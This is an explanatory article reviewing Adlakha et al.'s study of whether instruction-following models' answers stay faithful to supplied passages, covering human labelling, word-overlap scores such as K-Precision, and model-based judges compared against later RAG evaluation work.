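# Adlakha et al. on whether language models' answers stay faithful to the passages they are given

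## What counts as a faithful answer, and how people labelled it

A language model can answer a factual question from parametric knowledge, which is what it retained from training in its numerical parameters, or from text that a developer places in its input along with the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages likely to contain the answer, and the model writes its reply with those passages in its input. Microsoft's Bing Chat was an early RAG product. A RAG system can answer from documents that were not in the model's training data, but nothing forces the model to keep to them.

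Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues at Mila and McGill University in Montreal posted the first version of *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* in July 2023. The paper studies how closely models' answers keep to the passages they are given. In the final version, published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in May 2024, they test four instruction-following models, which are language models trained to carry out tasks described in plain language.

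### Correctness and faithfulness

Older question-answering systems produced answers of two or three words, and researchers graded them against an equally short reference answer. Chat models write whole sentences and often include information the question didn't ask for. In the study's opening example, the question is "Where are One Direction from?" and the reference answer is "London, England". GPT-3.5 replied that they are from London, England, and added that they are from Mullingar, Ireland. On exact match, the traditional all-or-nothing score, even the first half of that reply gets zero because it contains words beyond the reference. On F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, the first half gets 0.5 and the whole reply 0.36. Both scores are therefore lower for a good answer written as a full sentence. They also can't show whether Mullingar came from the supplied passage, because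 they compare the reply only with the reference answer.

Adlakha and colleagues therefore grade correctness and faithfulness separately. An answer is correct if the part that bears on the question gives the user the information they wanted. It is faithful if everything in it either appears in the supplied passages or follows from them. The One Direction reply is correct but only partly faithful, because the passage mentions London but not Mullingar, although Adlakha and colleagues accept that Mullingar is a true answer.

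Adlakha et al. present faithfulness as a more limited goal than checking whether a model's additions are true. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Canada and the model replies that it is Ottawa, with a population of 1,017,449. Checking whether that figure is true would require an independent authority on any fact a model might add, which Adlakha et al. did not have. They could, however, compare the figure with the passage.

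Adlakha et al. also value faithfulness for its own sake. Users can check a faithful answer against the text behind it. Whoever runs the system can change what it tells people by changing the documents, without retraining the model, but only if the answers follow the documents. Adlakha et al. add a caveat that is easily lost in later discussion of "hallucination", which is that an unfaithful answer may still be accurate because the model may have drawn on sound parametric knowledge. They criticize such knowledge because people find it hard to inspect and modify.

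It is debatable whether Mullingar belongs in the same category as an invented fact, and some later researchers have labelled such cases separately. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries and created a category called Out-Dependent for sentences that the document implies only when combined with outside knowledge. In one case, the document mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters. Whether a reader would call that supported depends on how well they know golf. About 9% of the sentences fell into this category, while about 15% were fabricated or contradicted the document. These proportions may not hold for answers to questions, since the sentences came from summaries. The Montreal team's scheme has no category like Out-Dependent, so its count of unfaithful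 answers mixes true additions with false ones.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use "faithful" more strictly in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model relied on that document. A model can instead answer from prior belief and cite a document that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalization. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense.

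Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured the same thing by replacing a fact in all the retrieved passages with a false one and asking the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, and one that repeated the original value had used its memory. Across six models, memory accounted for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims.

Adlakha and colleagues' definition of "faithful" is thus close to Wallat and colleagues' definition of "correct." If a model's statement that One Direction came from London is based on its training and the passage merely confirms it, the statement is faithful by Adlakha and colleagues' definition but not by Wallat and colleagues' stricter one. The weaker definition is easier to use because a human reader needs only the answer and the passage to apply it.

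### Questions, models and prompt

All three datasets in the study are based on Wikipedia. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google. HotpotQA contains questions that require reading at least two passages together, and TopiOCQA contains conversations, where a question may make sense only given earlier ones. The authors used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, 7,405 from HotpotQA and 2,514 from TopiOCQA. Reference answers average about two words in the first two datasets and eleven in TopiOCQA.

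The four models differ mainly in their training. Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, was trained on more than 1,800 tasks, including the training portions of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so only TopiOCQA was new to it. Alpaca, with 7 billion parameters, is a LLaMA model that a Stanford group trained on demonstrations generated by GPT-3. OpenAI has not published the exact mix of tasks used to train GPT-3.5 (the "turbo" version). The fourth model is the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama-2. All four are now several generations old.

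Each model received the same basic prompt: the instruction "Please answer the following question given the following passages", then the title and text of each passage, then the question. For TopiOCQA the conversation so far took the place of the question. The authors gave no worked examples. The instruction also does not tell the model to use *only* the passages, so a model that volunteered Mullingar was not disobeying anyone. The human labels measure how closely the models kept to the text when nobody had told them to. (For a separate test of abstention, that is, declining to answer, the authors used a stricter instruction.)

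The limit on reply length, which affects how much models could add, seems to have changed. The 2023 version lists a limit of 50 tokens (roughly 50 words) per reply, while the sample command in *instruct-qa*, McGill-NLP's code release for the study, allows 500. The release also includes the models' replies and the human labels, so readers can check individual labels.

### The labelling

A model can hardly be both faithful and helpful when the search system gives it a useless passage. To keep search errors out of the faithfulness labels, Adlakha et al. gave each model the gold passage, the one the dataset marks as containing the answer, instead of search results. HotpotQA and TopiOCQA come with gold passages, and HotpotQA has more than one per question. For Natural Questions, the 2023 version explains, the authors had to find their own by entering the question and reference answer together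 into BM25, a standard keyword-search method, and taking the top result. Sometimes that result shared words with the question and answer but didn't help answer the question, so the annotators first had to confirm that the passage was relevant.

Adlakha and colleagues drew 50 questions at random from each of three datasets and had four models answer all 150, which gave 600 answers. They hired four graduate students in natural language processing to label them. The students saw the question, the answer and the gold passage, and marked whether the passage supported the answer "fully", "partially" or "not at all". Two students labelled each answer, and when they disagreed, the researchers collected a third label and took the majority.

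The first two labels matched on 518 of the 600 answers (86.33%), and the other 82 needed a third opinion. Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance (0% means no better than chance, 100% means perfect), was 70.57%. The same students agreed more often when judging correctness, though they had only two labels to choose from. On a separate set of 1,200 answers, of which they judged 961 correct, they agreed 92.42% of the time, with a kappa of 76.4%.

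Adlakha et al. removed answers whose passage was irrelevant, which left 544. The students had marked about 464 of these (85.3%) as fully supported, 49 (9%) as partially supported and 31 (5.7%) as not supported at all. The study's evidence on what unfaithful answers look like therefore comes from about 80 answers.

One answer labelled "partially" concerns the flight speed of dragonflies. The passage gives a maximum of 22 to 34 miles per hour, an average cruising speed of about 9.9, and a rate of 100 body-lengths per second in forward flight. GPT-3.5 answered that dragonflies reach around 30 miles per hour, cruise at about 10 to 15, and can cover 100 body-lengths per second. The body-length figure matches the passage and the maximum falls within its range, but the cruising speed is higher than the passage's. Adlakha et al. describe this as typical of answers with this label, which follow the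 passage's wording but change a detail or two.

Answers marked "not at all" tend to be short and made up. Asked when manufacturers replaced lead with graphite in pencils, Flan-T5 replied "1835". The passage gives no date for such a change, and it contains the correct answer, which is that pencils never contained lead.

The 2023 version gives another example of an unfaithful reply, and this one is also wrong. Asked which documentary, *Pond Hockey* or *I.O.U.S.A.*, deals with fiscal issues, Alpaca named *Pond Hockey*, then correctly described *I.O.U.S.A.* as a film about the United States national debt.

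### What changed between the two versions

The labelling in the first version was smaller. It covered GPT-3.5, Flan-T5 and Alpaca but not Llama-2, and after the relevance check it came to 405 answers: three models on 39 questions from Natural Questions, 47 from HotpotQA and 49 from TopiOCQA. Eleven of the 15 discarded questions came from Natural Questions, and the authors suspected their keyword search. A "partially" supported answer scored 0.5. With that half credit, the average human scores, as percentages, were:

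| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TopiOCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.5 | 96.8 | 88.8 |
| Alpaca | 83.3 | 93.6 | 79.6 |

Flan-T5 scores highest on every dataset, but by small margins. With 39 answers per model on Natural Questions, one answer changes a model's score by more than two and a half points, so the gap there between Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 is equivalent to one and a half answers.

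In the final version, "partially" scores 0, the same as "not at all". This change matters most where the authors compare human judgments with automatic scores such as K-Precision, their word-overlap measure. The final labels average 85.3%, but would average 89.8% if "partially" earned half credit. The stricter rule fits the definition better, since a faithful answer must have support for every statement. It also makes the scores depend more on how the students separated "fully" from "partially", and therefore on whether they caught every unsupported statement.

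Some evidence suggests that when people give one label to a whole text, they pass it if most of it is sound and miss the slips. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) used five language models to check, sentence by sentence, four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful as a whole. All five models objected to the same text in 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection. A human reviewer then examined 78 of the sentences that all five had flagged and confirmed 61 as unfaithful.

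The Montreal students also gave one label per answer. But they could choose "partially", and many of the answers were far shorter than a summary, so the effect is probably weaker in their labels. If it is present, the 85.3% figure is too high.

Annotators may agree more often when they judge smaller units. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which concerns medical claims, two annotators used nearly the same three labels on single claims, each paired with a single quotation. They agreed on 64 of 70 pairs, with a kappa of 0.853. These figures are only loosely comparable with the Montreal ones, because the 2026 sample deliberately included many quotations that supported the claim only partly or not at all, whereas the Montreal students mostly saw good answers.

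A sample of mostly good answers makes it harder to assess both annotator agreement and automatic scores. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) had three annotators rate 100 replies from a deployed RAG system for faithfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. The mean rating was 4.78, but chance-corrected agreement was almost zero (0.01), which the paper attributes to nearly all the ratings being at the top of the scale. The 2024 labels are less lopsided, and the students' agreement was respectable. Still, they include only 80 imperfect answers across four models and three datasets, or fewer than seven per combination on average, and any automatic score meant to replace the students has to be judged largely on how it handles those 80.

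## Scoring faithfulness by word overlap

The three datasets contain 13,529 questions, so four models produce about 54,000 answers, far more than four graduate students could label. Adlakha and colleagues therefore looked for an automatic score that would agree with the students' labels. The simplest candidates count the words an answer shares with the passage. They need no second model, and anyone can check the result by hand.

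### From K-F1 to K-Precision

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) had already used a word-overlap score, Knowledge F1 (K-F1), to measure how closely a chatbot's replies followed their source text. One of its datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia, contains conversations in which one of the two people could consult Wikipedia. K-F1 compares a reply with the Wikipedia text that the human used. The text generator BART-Large scored 17.7 with no Wikipedia text, 26.0 when it had to search for the text, and 61.2 when the researchers gave it the right text. The human's own reply scored only 35.9, and copying the Wikipedia text unchanged scored 100. Even for chatbots, a high K-F1 showed that a reply was close to its source but not necessarily that it was good.

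K-F1 combines two simpler scores. Let *a* be the number of tokens in the answer, *k* the number in the passage, and *m* the number they share. Then:

- K-Precision = *m* / *a*, the share of the answer that occurs in the passage
- K-Recall = *m* / *k*, the share of the passage that occurs in the answer
- K-F1 = 2*m* / (*a* + *k*), the harmonic mean of K-Precision and K-Recall

Suppose a 10-token answer comes entirely from a 100-token passage. Its K-Precision is 100, its K-Recall is 10 and its K-F1 is about 18 (all as percentages). The answer may be perfect, but its K-F1 is low because it leaves out the other 90 tokens, which the user probably didn't ask for. If a 40-token answer to the same question has 30 tokens from the passage and 10 that aren't in it, K-Precision drops to 75, but K-F1 rises to about 43.

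Adlakha and colleagues argue that K-F1 is wrong for question answering because a faithful answer should be contained in the passage but may use only a small part of it. They therefore proposed K-Precision. Passage length affects this score only because a longer passage offers more words to match.

They also tested K-F1++ and K-Precision++, versions of K-F1 and K-Precision that ignore any word of the answer that already occurs in the question or the earlier conversation. *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots* (Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues, 2023) introduced K-F1++ and found that people prefer and trust systems that repeat their own words back to them. K-F1++ ignores these words because repeating them isn't evidence that a model used the passage.

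In the One Direction reply, K-Precision++ gives the unsupported place name more weight, as intended. The reply "One Direction are from London, England and Mullingar, Ireland" has nine tokens. If the passage contains all of them except "Mullingar" and "Ireland", K-Precision is 7/9, or 78. K-Precision++ leaves out the four words that echo the question. Three of the remaining five tokens are in the passage, so the score is 60.

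### Agreement with the human labels

The study uses Spearman correlation to compare each score with the students' labels. This measures how closely two rankings agree, where 100 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −100 means the reverse order. The final labels have only two values (fully supported or not), so a high correlation means that fully supported answers tend to get higher scores.

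| Score | Final version (2024) | First version (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| K-Precision | 49.8 | 46.5 |
| K-Precision++ | 43.6 | not tested |
| K-F1++ | −5.5 | not tested |
| K-F1 | −10.3 | −2.7 |
| K-Recall | −13.9 | −4.3 |

K-F1's correlation is negative, probably because the score roughly tracks answer length. When the passage is much longer than the answer, the sum *a* + *k* barely changes between answers, so K-F1 mostly depends on the number of matching tokens. Longer answers have more matching tokens, but also more room for an unsupported detail. In the first version, the students marked all 47 of Flan-T5's HotpotQA answers as fully supported, and these generally short answers had an average K-F1 of 3.0. GPT-3.5 averaged 15.9 and Alpaca 11.5 on the same questions, though the students marked down some answers from each. K-Recall has the same problem more directly, because it divides the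 matches by *k* alone. A high K-F1 still isn't a reliable warning sign, because the correlation of −10.3 is weak and the first version's −2.7 is indistinguishable from zero.

The lopsided labels lower K-Precision's Spearman correlation of 49.8. Only about 15% of the answers were labelled less than "fully" faithful, so even a graded score that placed every faithful answer above every unfaithful one would reach a correlation only in the sixties. Calculating from the published figures, K-Precision scores a random faithful answer above a random unfaithful one nearly nine times in ten, counting ties as half. A yes-or-no judge has no such ceiling, so GPT-4's 55.0 in that role isn't quite comparable. Some of K-Precision's success may also come from differences between models, because the figure pools all four, and Flan-T5's answers are both the shortest and the most often faithful.

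K-Precision++ does worse than K-Precision, and Adlakha and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that removing the question's words leaves few words in short answers, which makes the score unstable. Another possible reason appears in the *Pond Hockey* answer.

### What the count misses

Alpaca's answer names the wrong film, yet its K-Precision is 82.35, slightly above GPT-3.5's average on HotpotQA. The answer first says that *Pond Hockey* "delves into fiscal issues", a phrase taken from the question. It then says that *I.O.U.S.A.*, the right film, "focuses on the shape and impact of the United States national debt".

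The first version prints the score without the working, but it can be reconstructed. Without articles and punctuation, the answer has 17 tokens. Fourteen of them occur in the two passages, which gives 82.35%. The printed K-F1 of 15.91 also fits if the passages have 159 tokens in total. The answer's mistake is "Pond Hockey", but both words count as matches because one passage is about that film. The three tokens that don't match, "delves", "into" and "issues", all come from the question.

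Correcting the answer by replacing *Pond Hockey* with *I.O.U.S.A.* slightly lowers its score, to 81.25, with 13 of 16 tokens matching. K-Precision++ doesn't help either. It drops the film titles and the phrase about fiscal issues, and the ten remaining tokens all occur in the passage, so the wrong answer would score 100.

*Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Few-Shot Generation of Content-Grounded QA Conversations* (2024) uses a later variant of lexical precision that removes common words such as "of" and "on", which match almost any passage, and reduces the rest to their stems. It also uses a separate factual-consistency score. With the common words removed, 11 of the 13 remaining words in the *Pond Hockey* answer match, for a score of about 85. Counting a different set of words would not catch this error, because the error is in how the answer combines them.

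Negation causes a similar problem. The pencil passage mentions a common misconception that the graphite in a pencil is lead, and then says that it never contained lead. The answer "the graphite in the pencil is lead" would score 100 on K-Precision, because every word appears in the passage. Adlakha and colleagues discuss negation only as a weakness of Recall, their correctness score, and reply that question-answering models tend to affirm rather than negate. That reply is a weaker defense of K-Precision, because a model can affirm something that the passage denies.

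Flan-T5's actual answer to the pencil question, "1835", rightly scores 0. But a one-token answer can only score 0 or 100, so a well-supported "yes" would also score 0 unless the passage contains that word.

A wrong number barely lowers the K-Precision of a longer answer. The dragonfly answer, with its inflated cruising speed, scores 72.97. The wrong figure, "10-15", lowers the score no more than a harmless word like "also" would. The answer also uses "miles per hour" where the passage has "mph", and such differences in wording probably lower the score more than the error does. A wrong number taken from elsewhere in the passage doesn't lower the score at all. For example, the dragonfly passage gives a backward speed of three body-lengths per second, so an answer giving that figure for forward flight would score 100.

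Paraphrasing lowers K-Precision, because the metric counts only words that appear in the passage. An answer with "four" where the passage has "4", or "Indian" where it has "from India", scores lower even though the passage supports it. A model that quotes the passage will therefore score higher than an equally faithful model that paraphrases it.

### Copying and padding

The easiest way to get a perfect K-Precision is to copy out the whole passage, as Adlakha and colleagues acknowledge. Copying would also raise Recall, because the gold passage normally contains the reference answer. A model could therefore score high on both of the study's main word-overlap measures without answering the question. K-F1 also rewards copying, as the 2021 chatbot study had already shown when pasted Wikipedia text got a perfect score.

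Adlakha et al. reply that a model that copies whatever it receives would fail a separate test. In that test, they give the model an irrelevant passage and instruct it to say "I don't know" if the passage doesn't contain the answer.

This works against a model that copies indiscriminately, but a model could do well on both tests by copying relevant passages and declining to answer from irrelevant ones. Strictly speaking, such a model would be faithful, since everything it wrote would be in the passage. Neither test measures concision, so neither would penalize the model for leaving its users to find the answer in the copied text.

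Padding an answer with phrases from the source is a more realistic worry than wholesale copying. The first sentence of the *Pond Hockey* answer contains the mistake and scores 50 by itself, because three of its six tokens appear in the passages. The second sentence is nearly a quotation and scores 100, which brings the total to 82. Any model that follows a shaky claim with a few accurate phrases from the source will raise its score in the same way, whether or not anyone intends to game the metric. The test with irrelevant passages can't detect this, because the padding occurs when the passage is relevant.

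### Saying too little and saying too much

Checking whole claims instead of words would remove many of these problems, but a model could still get an almost perfect precision score by making one safe statement and leaving out everything else, as Santillana (2026) points out in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*. Measuring what models leave out requires a full list of what they should have said, which ordinary question-answering datasets lack. Santillana built such a list from Formula 1 timing data, where simple rules can extract the pit stops, tyre changes and outcomes relevant to each strategic decision. Models then explained those decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

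In Portuguese, the most precise model, grok-4.3, had about 89% of its claims supported but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts. It came last when the score combined precision with coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, with lower precision (about 82%) but coverage of 0.84. Grok-4.3 also had coverage of 0.84 in English, so its low coverage in Portuguese isn't a general property of the model. When Santillana asked five models in English to state every fact the data supported, average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two of the five improved. In a second test, with weather forecasts, the most precise model was again not the most complete, although Santillana describes the effect as milder there because a forecast has fewer facts to omit.

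This criticism matters less for a question with a two-word answer. Someone who asks where One Direction are from doesn't need the rest of the passage, and the study scores correctness separately, so a response that doesn't answer the question loses points there. The criticism matters more for a question like "what was the watergate scandal?", which is in TopiOCQA, because one accurate sentence on Watergate could have a K-Precision of 100 and leave out most of the story. K-Recall wouldn't solve this, because it counts every word of the passage, relevant or not. The two kinds of precision also treat abstention differently. "I don't know" contains no claims to get wrong, but its words rarely occur in an encyclopedia passage, so its K-Precision is usually close to 0 even when declining is the right response.

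Long answers can distort a word-overlap score in the other direction. An appendix to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by a team at the company DatologyAI, compares two ways of measuring precision in image captions. Fourteen models described 4,870 images, each with three reference captions. The first method measured the share of a caption's content words that appeared in the references. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 split each caption into factual claims and checked them against the same references, excluding claims that the references didn't address.

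The two rankings of the 14 models had almost no relation to each other (Spearman correlation of −0.018). Qwen3.5-4B ranked last by word overlap, with a precision of 0.313, and first by the LLM judge, with 0.879. Its captions ran to about 5,200 characters and included its planning, with words like "identify" and "analysis" that no human caption would contain. Each of these words lowered its overlap score, but they didn't affect the judge's score because they made no claim about the image. Qwen's captions were seven times as long as another model's but contained only about 1.35 times as many claims.

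Captions are a harder case for word overlap than answers from a passage. Three short captions can't mention everything in an image, so a true detail may have no match, whereas a passage is by definition the standard for faithfulness. The judge's ranking is also open to dispute because the judge never saw the images, though the team checked 200 of its calls against them by hand. Still, the penalty for length works the same way in question answering. Suppose an answer has five tokens, all from the passage, and a model adds "Based on the passages provided" to the front. If only "on" occurs in the passage, K-Precision falls from 100 to 67, although the answer claims nothing new about the subject. A gap in K-Precision between a terse model and a wordy one can therefore reflect style as well as faithfulness.

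## Scoring faithfulness with a model as judge

K-Precision misses the error in the *Pond Hockey* answer because it counts words but ignores how they combine. A model that reads the answer with the passage could in principle catch it. Adlakha and colleagues tried several model-based scores on the same 544 labelled answers, and only GPT-4 had a higher correlation with the students' labels than K-Precision's 49.8.

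| Model-based score | Spearman correlation with the human labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 55.0 |
| Q², comparing answers with an inference model | 28.9 |
| Q², comparing answers by shared words | 28.7 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 23.9 |
| BERTScore precision | 23.1 |
| FaithCritic | 11.3 |
| BERTScore F1 | −0.5 |
| BERTScore recall | −16.8 |

### Similarity scores and trained detectors

BERTScore uses BERT, a 2018 Google language model that turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers reflecting the token's meaning in context. To compute precision, BERTScore matches each token in the answer with the most similar token in the passage and averages the similarities. Recall does the same starting from the passage's tokens, and F1 combines the two. Comparing vectors should fix one of K-Precision's faults, since "mph" and "miles per hour" should have similar vectors.

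As with plain word overlap, only precision has a positive correlation, and it is less than half of K-Precision's. Comparing vectors may give too much credit to words that are similar but not interchangeable. "Mullingar" and "London" are both places that a band could come from, so the unsupported name still matches a word in the passage fairly closely.

FaithCritic is a classifier trained to predict whether a reply contains anything that its source text doesn't support. Q² picks a phrase in the reply, generates a question that the phrase answers, and has a second model answer that question from the passage. If the two answers match, the reply is consistent with the passage on that point. For the dragonfly answer, Q² might generate the question "What is the average cruising speed of a dragonfly?" The reply and the passage give different speeds, so Q² should catch an error that barely lowered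 the K-Precision score. One version of Q² compares the two answers by their shared words, and the other uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

Researchers developed both detectors for chatbots that converse about a supplied text. Adlakha and colleagues conclude that such detectors don't generalize well to question answering, but they don't say why. Answer length may be part of the reason. Chatbot replies are usually full sentences, whereas Flan-T5's whole answer to the pencil question was "1835". That number is a claim only when read with the question, but Q² generates its own questions from the reply.

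### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges

The prompted judges do see the question, along with the answer and the passage. The prompt, which McGill-NLP published with the code, calls the model "CompareGPT", a machine for verifying groundedness. The model must reply "yes" if the passage states or implies everything in the answer, and "no" if the answer contains any specific detail that the passage doesn't support. "Mullingar" alone would therefore be enough for a "no" on the whole One Direction reply. This matches the final version's rule that a "partially" supported answer counts as unfaithful. The prompt also forbids any output except "yes" or "no", so the model can't write out a check of each detail first.

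To see what the correlations mean, suppose a judge rejected 80 of the 544 answers, as many as the students did. A correlation of 55.0 would mean that the students had also rejected about 49 of those 80. With GPT-3.5's correlation of 23.9, the overlap would be about 28, and if the judge rejected 80 answers at random, it would be about 12.

GPT-3.5 was much better at judging correctness than faithfulness. Its correlation with human labels for correctness was 61.4, compared with 67.5 for GPT-4 and 60.0 for Recall. The correctness judge compares the answer with a reference that is often only two words long, and its prompt allows extra information. The faithfulness judge has to check every detail against a whole passage, so it has many more chances to miss something. Adlakha and colleagues were surprised that counting words beat GPT-3.5 at this task, and took it as a sign that faithfulness was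 still hard for language models to verify.

Although GPT-4 had the highest correlation, Adlakha et al. used K-Precision for their large-scale results. They said that a proprietary model's fees made it impractical for large datasets, and that other researchers had found systematic biases in LLM judges. GPT-4's lead is also doubtful, though they don't mention this. K-Precision correctly ranks nearly 90% of pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers. For a yes/no judge with GPT-4's correlation, the equivalent figure is about 77% if it rejected 80 answers, and at most 87% however many it rejected. This comparison favors K-Precision, because it can give many different scores and the judge only two.

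### Checking one claim at a time

A yes/no judge gives the same verdict to an answer with one slip and a wholly invented answer. RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit that Shahul Es and three colleagues presented in 2024, includes a graded alternative. A language model splits the answer into short statements and checks each one against the passages. The score is the share of statements that the passages support.

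Suppose a model's answer makes four statements: Ottawa is the capital of Canada, lies in Ontario, stands on the Ottawa River and has 1,017,449 inhabitants. If the passage supports all but the population, the score is 3/4, while the yes/no judge should reply "no".

The *Pond Hockey* answer contains two main statements, one wrong and one right, so it would score 0.5, well below its K-Precision of 82. But padding could still raise the score. With eight more accurate statements from the passages, nine of ten would have support and the answer would score 0.9, even though it would still name the wrong film first. The score also depends on how the model divides the answer into statements, because splitting a correct sentence into three statements instead of one raises the score.

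### Comparison with human ratings in MTRAG

Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) used RAGAS in *MTRAG*, alongside scores adapted from the Montreal study. Their benchmark, built at IBM, has 110 conversations with 842 questions, drawing on Wikipedia, a personal finance forum, government websites and technical documentation. They measured faithfulness with Bert-K-Precision, which is BERTScore precision computed against the passages. They combined it with two scores that compare the answer with a human-edited reference answer: Bert-Recall, which measures completeness, and Rouge-L, which measures how far the two share the same words in the same order.

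The combination is a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of the three scores is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.54. A model therefore gains less from wholesale copying than it would under K-Precision alone. If it pasted in a long passage, it would score well on Bert-K-Precision and probably on Bert-Recall, but its Rouge-L would be lower because most of the text wouldn't be in the reference.

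For the human comparison, Katsis and colleagues took 159 questions and had three annotators rate the reference answers and answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The annotators scored faithfulness and three other qualities from 1 to 4, and also chose between answers in pairs. On the questions that the passages could at least partly answer, both models averaged 3.5 for faithfulness and the references averaged 3.8. The RAGAS scores were 0.80 and 0.78 for the models and 0.86 for the references.

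Katsis and colleagues report that both Bert-K-Precision and RAGAS correlated well with the faithfulness ratings. Bert-K-Precision did better than the Montreal labels would suggest, since BERTScore precision scored only 23.1 there. The MTRAG references average 97 words, so the score averages over far more tokens than it did with Flan-T5's short answers, which may make it steadier.

Faithfulness scores were poor predictors of which answer people preferred. On the same −100 to 100 scale, RAGAS had a correlation of 1 with the annotators' choices, compared with 24 for the harmonic mean and 33 for an LLM judge that was also given the reference answer. Faithfulness may have predicted preferences poorly partly because the annotators rated the two models equally faithful and so chose between them on other qualities.

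Comparing answers with a reference has its own risk, because the reference can be wrong. In one of the benchmark's printed examples, a user asks how many films Doctor Strange appears in. GPT-4o's list includes *Doctor Strange in the Multiverse of Madness*, a real film that the passages don't mention, so this is the same kind of error as in the Mullingar example. But the reference answer is also wrong, because it lists *The Amazing Spider-Man* as a film when the passage is describing the comic book. Bert-K-Precision would hardly penalize that error, because the title is in the passage, and the two reference-based scores would reward a model for repeating it.

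RAGAS also handles abstention badly. On 55 questions that the passages couldn't answer, it gave the reference answers an average score of 0.18, although most of them correctly declined to answer. Katsis and colleagues therefore first ran a separate judge that detected replies such as "I don't know" with over 97% accuracy. They gave such a reply full marks if the passages lacked the answer and zero if the passages contained it. The reference answers' average then rose to 0.87.

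In *MTRAG-UN*, a follow-up benchmark, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) replaced the proprietary GPT-4o-mini as judge with GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The correlations with human ratings stayed about the same or improved slightly. A research group can therefore judge answers on its own hardware without paying a fee for each one. It can also keep the judge unchanged for years, which is harder with a model that a company may update or withdraw.

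### How often judges are right

Correlation with ratings doesn't show how many errors a judge misses. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells RAG systems, has used a small trained detector called HHEM to rank models by how often they hallucinate. The researchers compared HHEM with other trained detectors and with general language models on four collections of summaries that people had labelled.

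Some methods judged the whole summary at once. Others checked it claim by claim, with the language models using a RAGAS prompt. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rate on faithful texts and its success rate on unfaithful ones. A coin toss gets 50%, and so does a judge that approves everything. These are averages over the four collections, using the better of two whole-summary prompts for each language model:

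| Judge | Whole summary | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 73.0% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 74.4% | 72.3% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, 7 billion (trained detector) | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, 110 million (trained detector) | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 58.6% | 67.8% |

Checking claim by claim helped the small Llama model a lot but made the strongest judges slightly worse, possibly because a strong model can already keep track of a whole summary and splitting it up removes context that some claims need. If GPT-4 had rejected 80 of the Montreal answers, it would have achieved about 77%, which is close to the best result here, though the texts are too different for a strict comparison.

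FaithBench, one of the collections, was hard for every judge. It contains ten models' summaries of each of 75 articles, which its creators chose because automatic detectors disagreed about them. No language model scored above 68.8% on it when judging without examples. The selection probably made some detectors look worse than they are, since HHEM and GPT-4o were among those used to choose the articles.

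Tamber and colleagues then tried giving the judge examples, in a method they call FaithJudge. Before the model judges one summary of an article, they show it the other nine, with the annotators' notes on what is wrong in each. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%. It caught 322 of 396 summaries with clearly unsupported or contradictory content and wrongly rejected 27 of 203 faithful ones. On a question-answering collection that includes answers from GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, the method raised balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 85.4%.

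The gain depends on people first labeling several answers based on the same text. That is practical for a leaderboard that gives every new model the same articles, but of little use to someone who wants to check a live system answering new questions.

FaithBench would label Mullingar "benign", its separate label for content that is true but absent from the article. Tamber and colleagues left these cases out of their accuracy figures. When they gave FaithJudge 84 such cases, it passed 50 and rejected 34. Under the Montreal definition, all 84 are unfaithful. FaithJudge could therefore rate a model as more faithful simply because its additions were true.

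Tamber and colleagues found some evidence that model judges don't favor their own answers. They had o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash rank a set of models that included Gemini and o3-mini. Both o3-mini and Llama ranked Gemini first, and Gemini ranked o3-mini narrowly ahead of itself. This test would miss a bias that all three judges share, such as a preference for a certain style of writing.

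The 2024 case for K-Precision is therefore much weaker now. Cost no longer rules out a judge for 54,000 short answers, and the judges in Vectara's test are older and weaker than today's models. A judge can also recognize a paraphrase or a denial, which K-Precision can't. For a new study, a current model would give a better main score than K-Precision, provided the researchers first test it on some human-labelled answers of the same kind. The Montreal labels are public and would work for short factual questions. K-Precision remains useful as a cross-check because it always gives the same answer the same score, and a reader can see which words lowered it.

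### Whether the model used the passage

Even a more accurate judge is given only the question, the answer and the passage, so its score can't show whether the model took its answer from the passage or from memory. To find out, researchers have to change the input and run the model again.

Wallat and colleagues did this with Command-R+, which Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They asked it questions from Natural Questions, supplying five retrieved documents each time, and collected the phrases for which it cited a source. These were short, with a median of four tokens. They then added a cited phrase to the end of a document that didn't support the claim and asked the question again.

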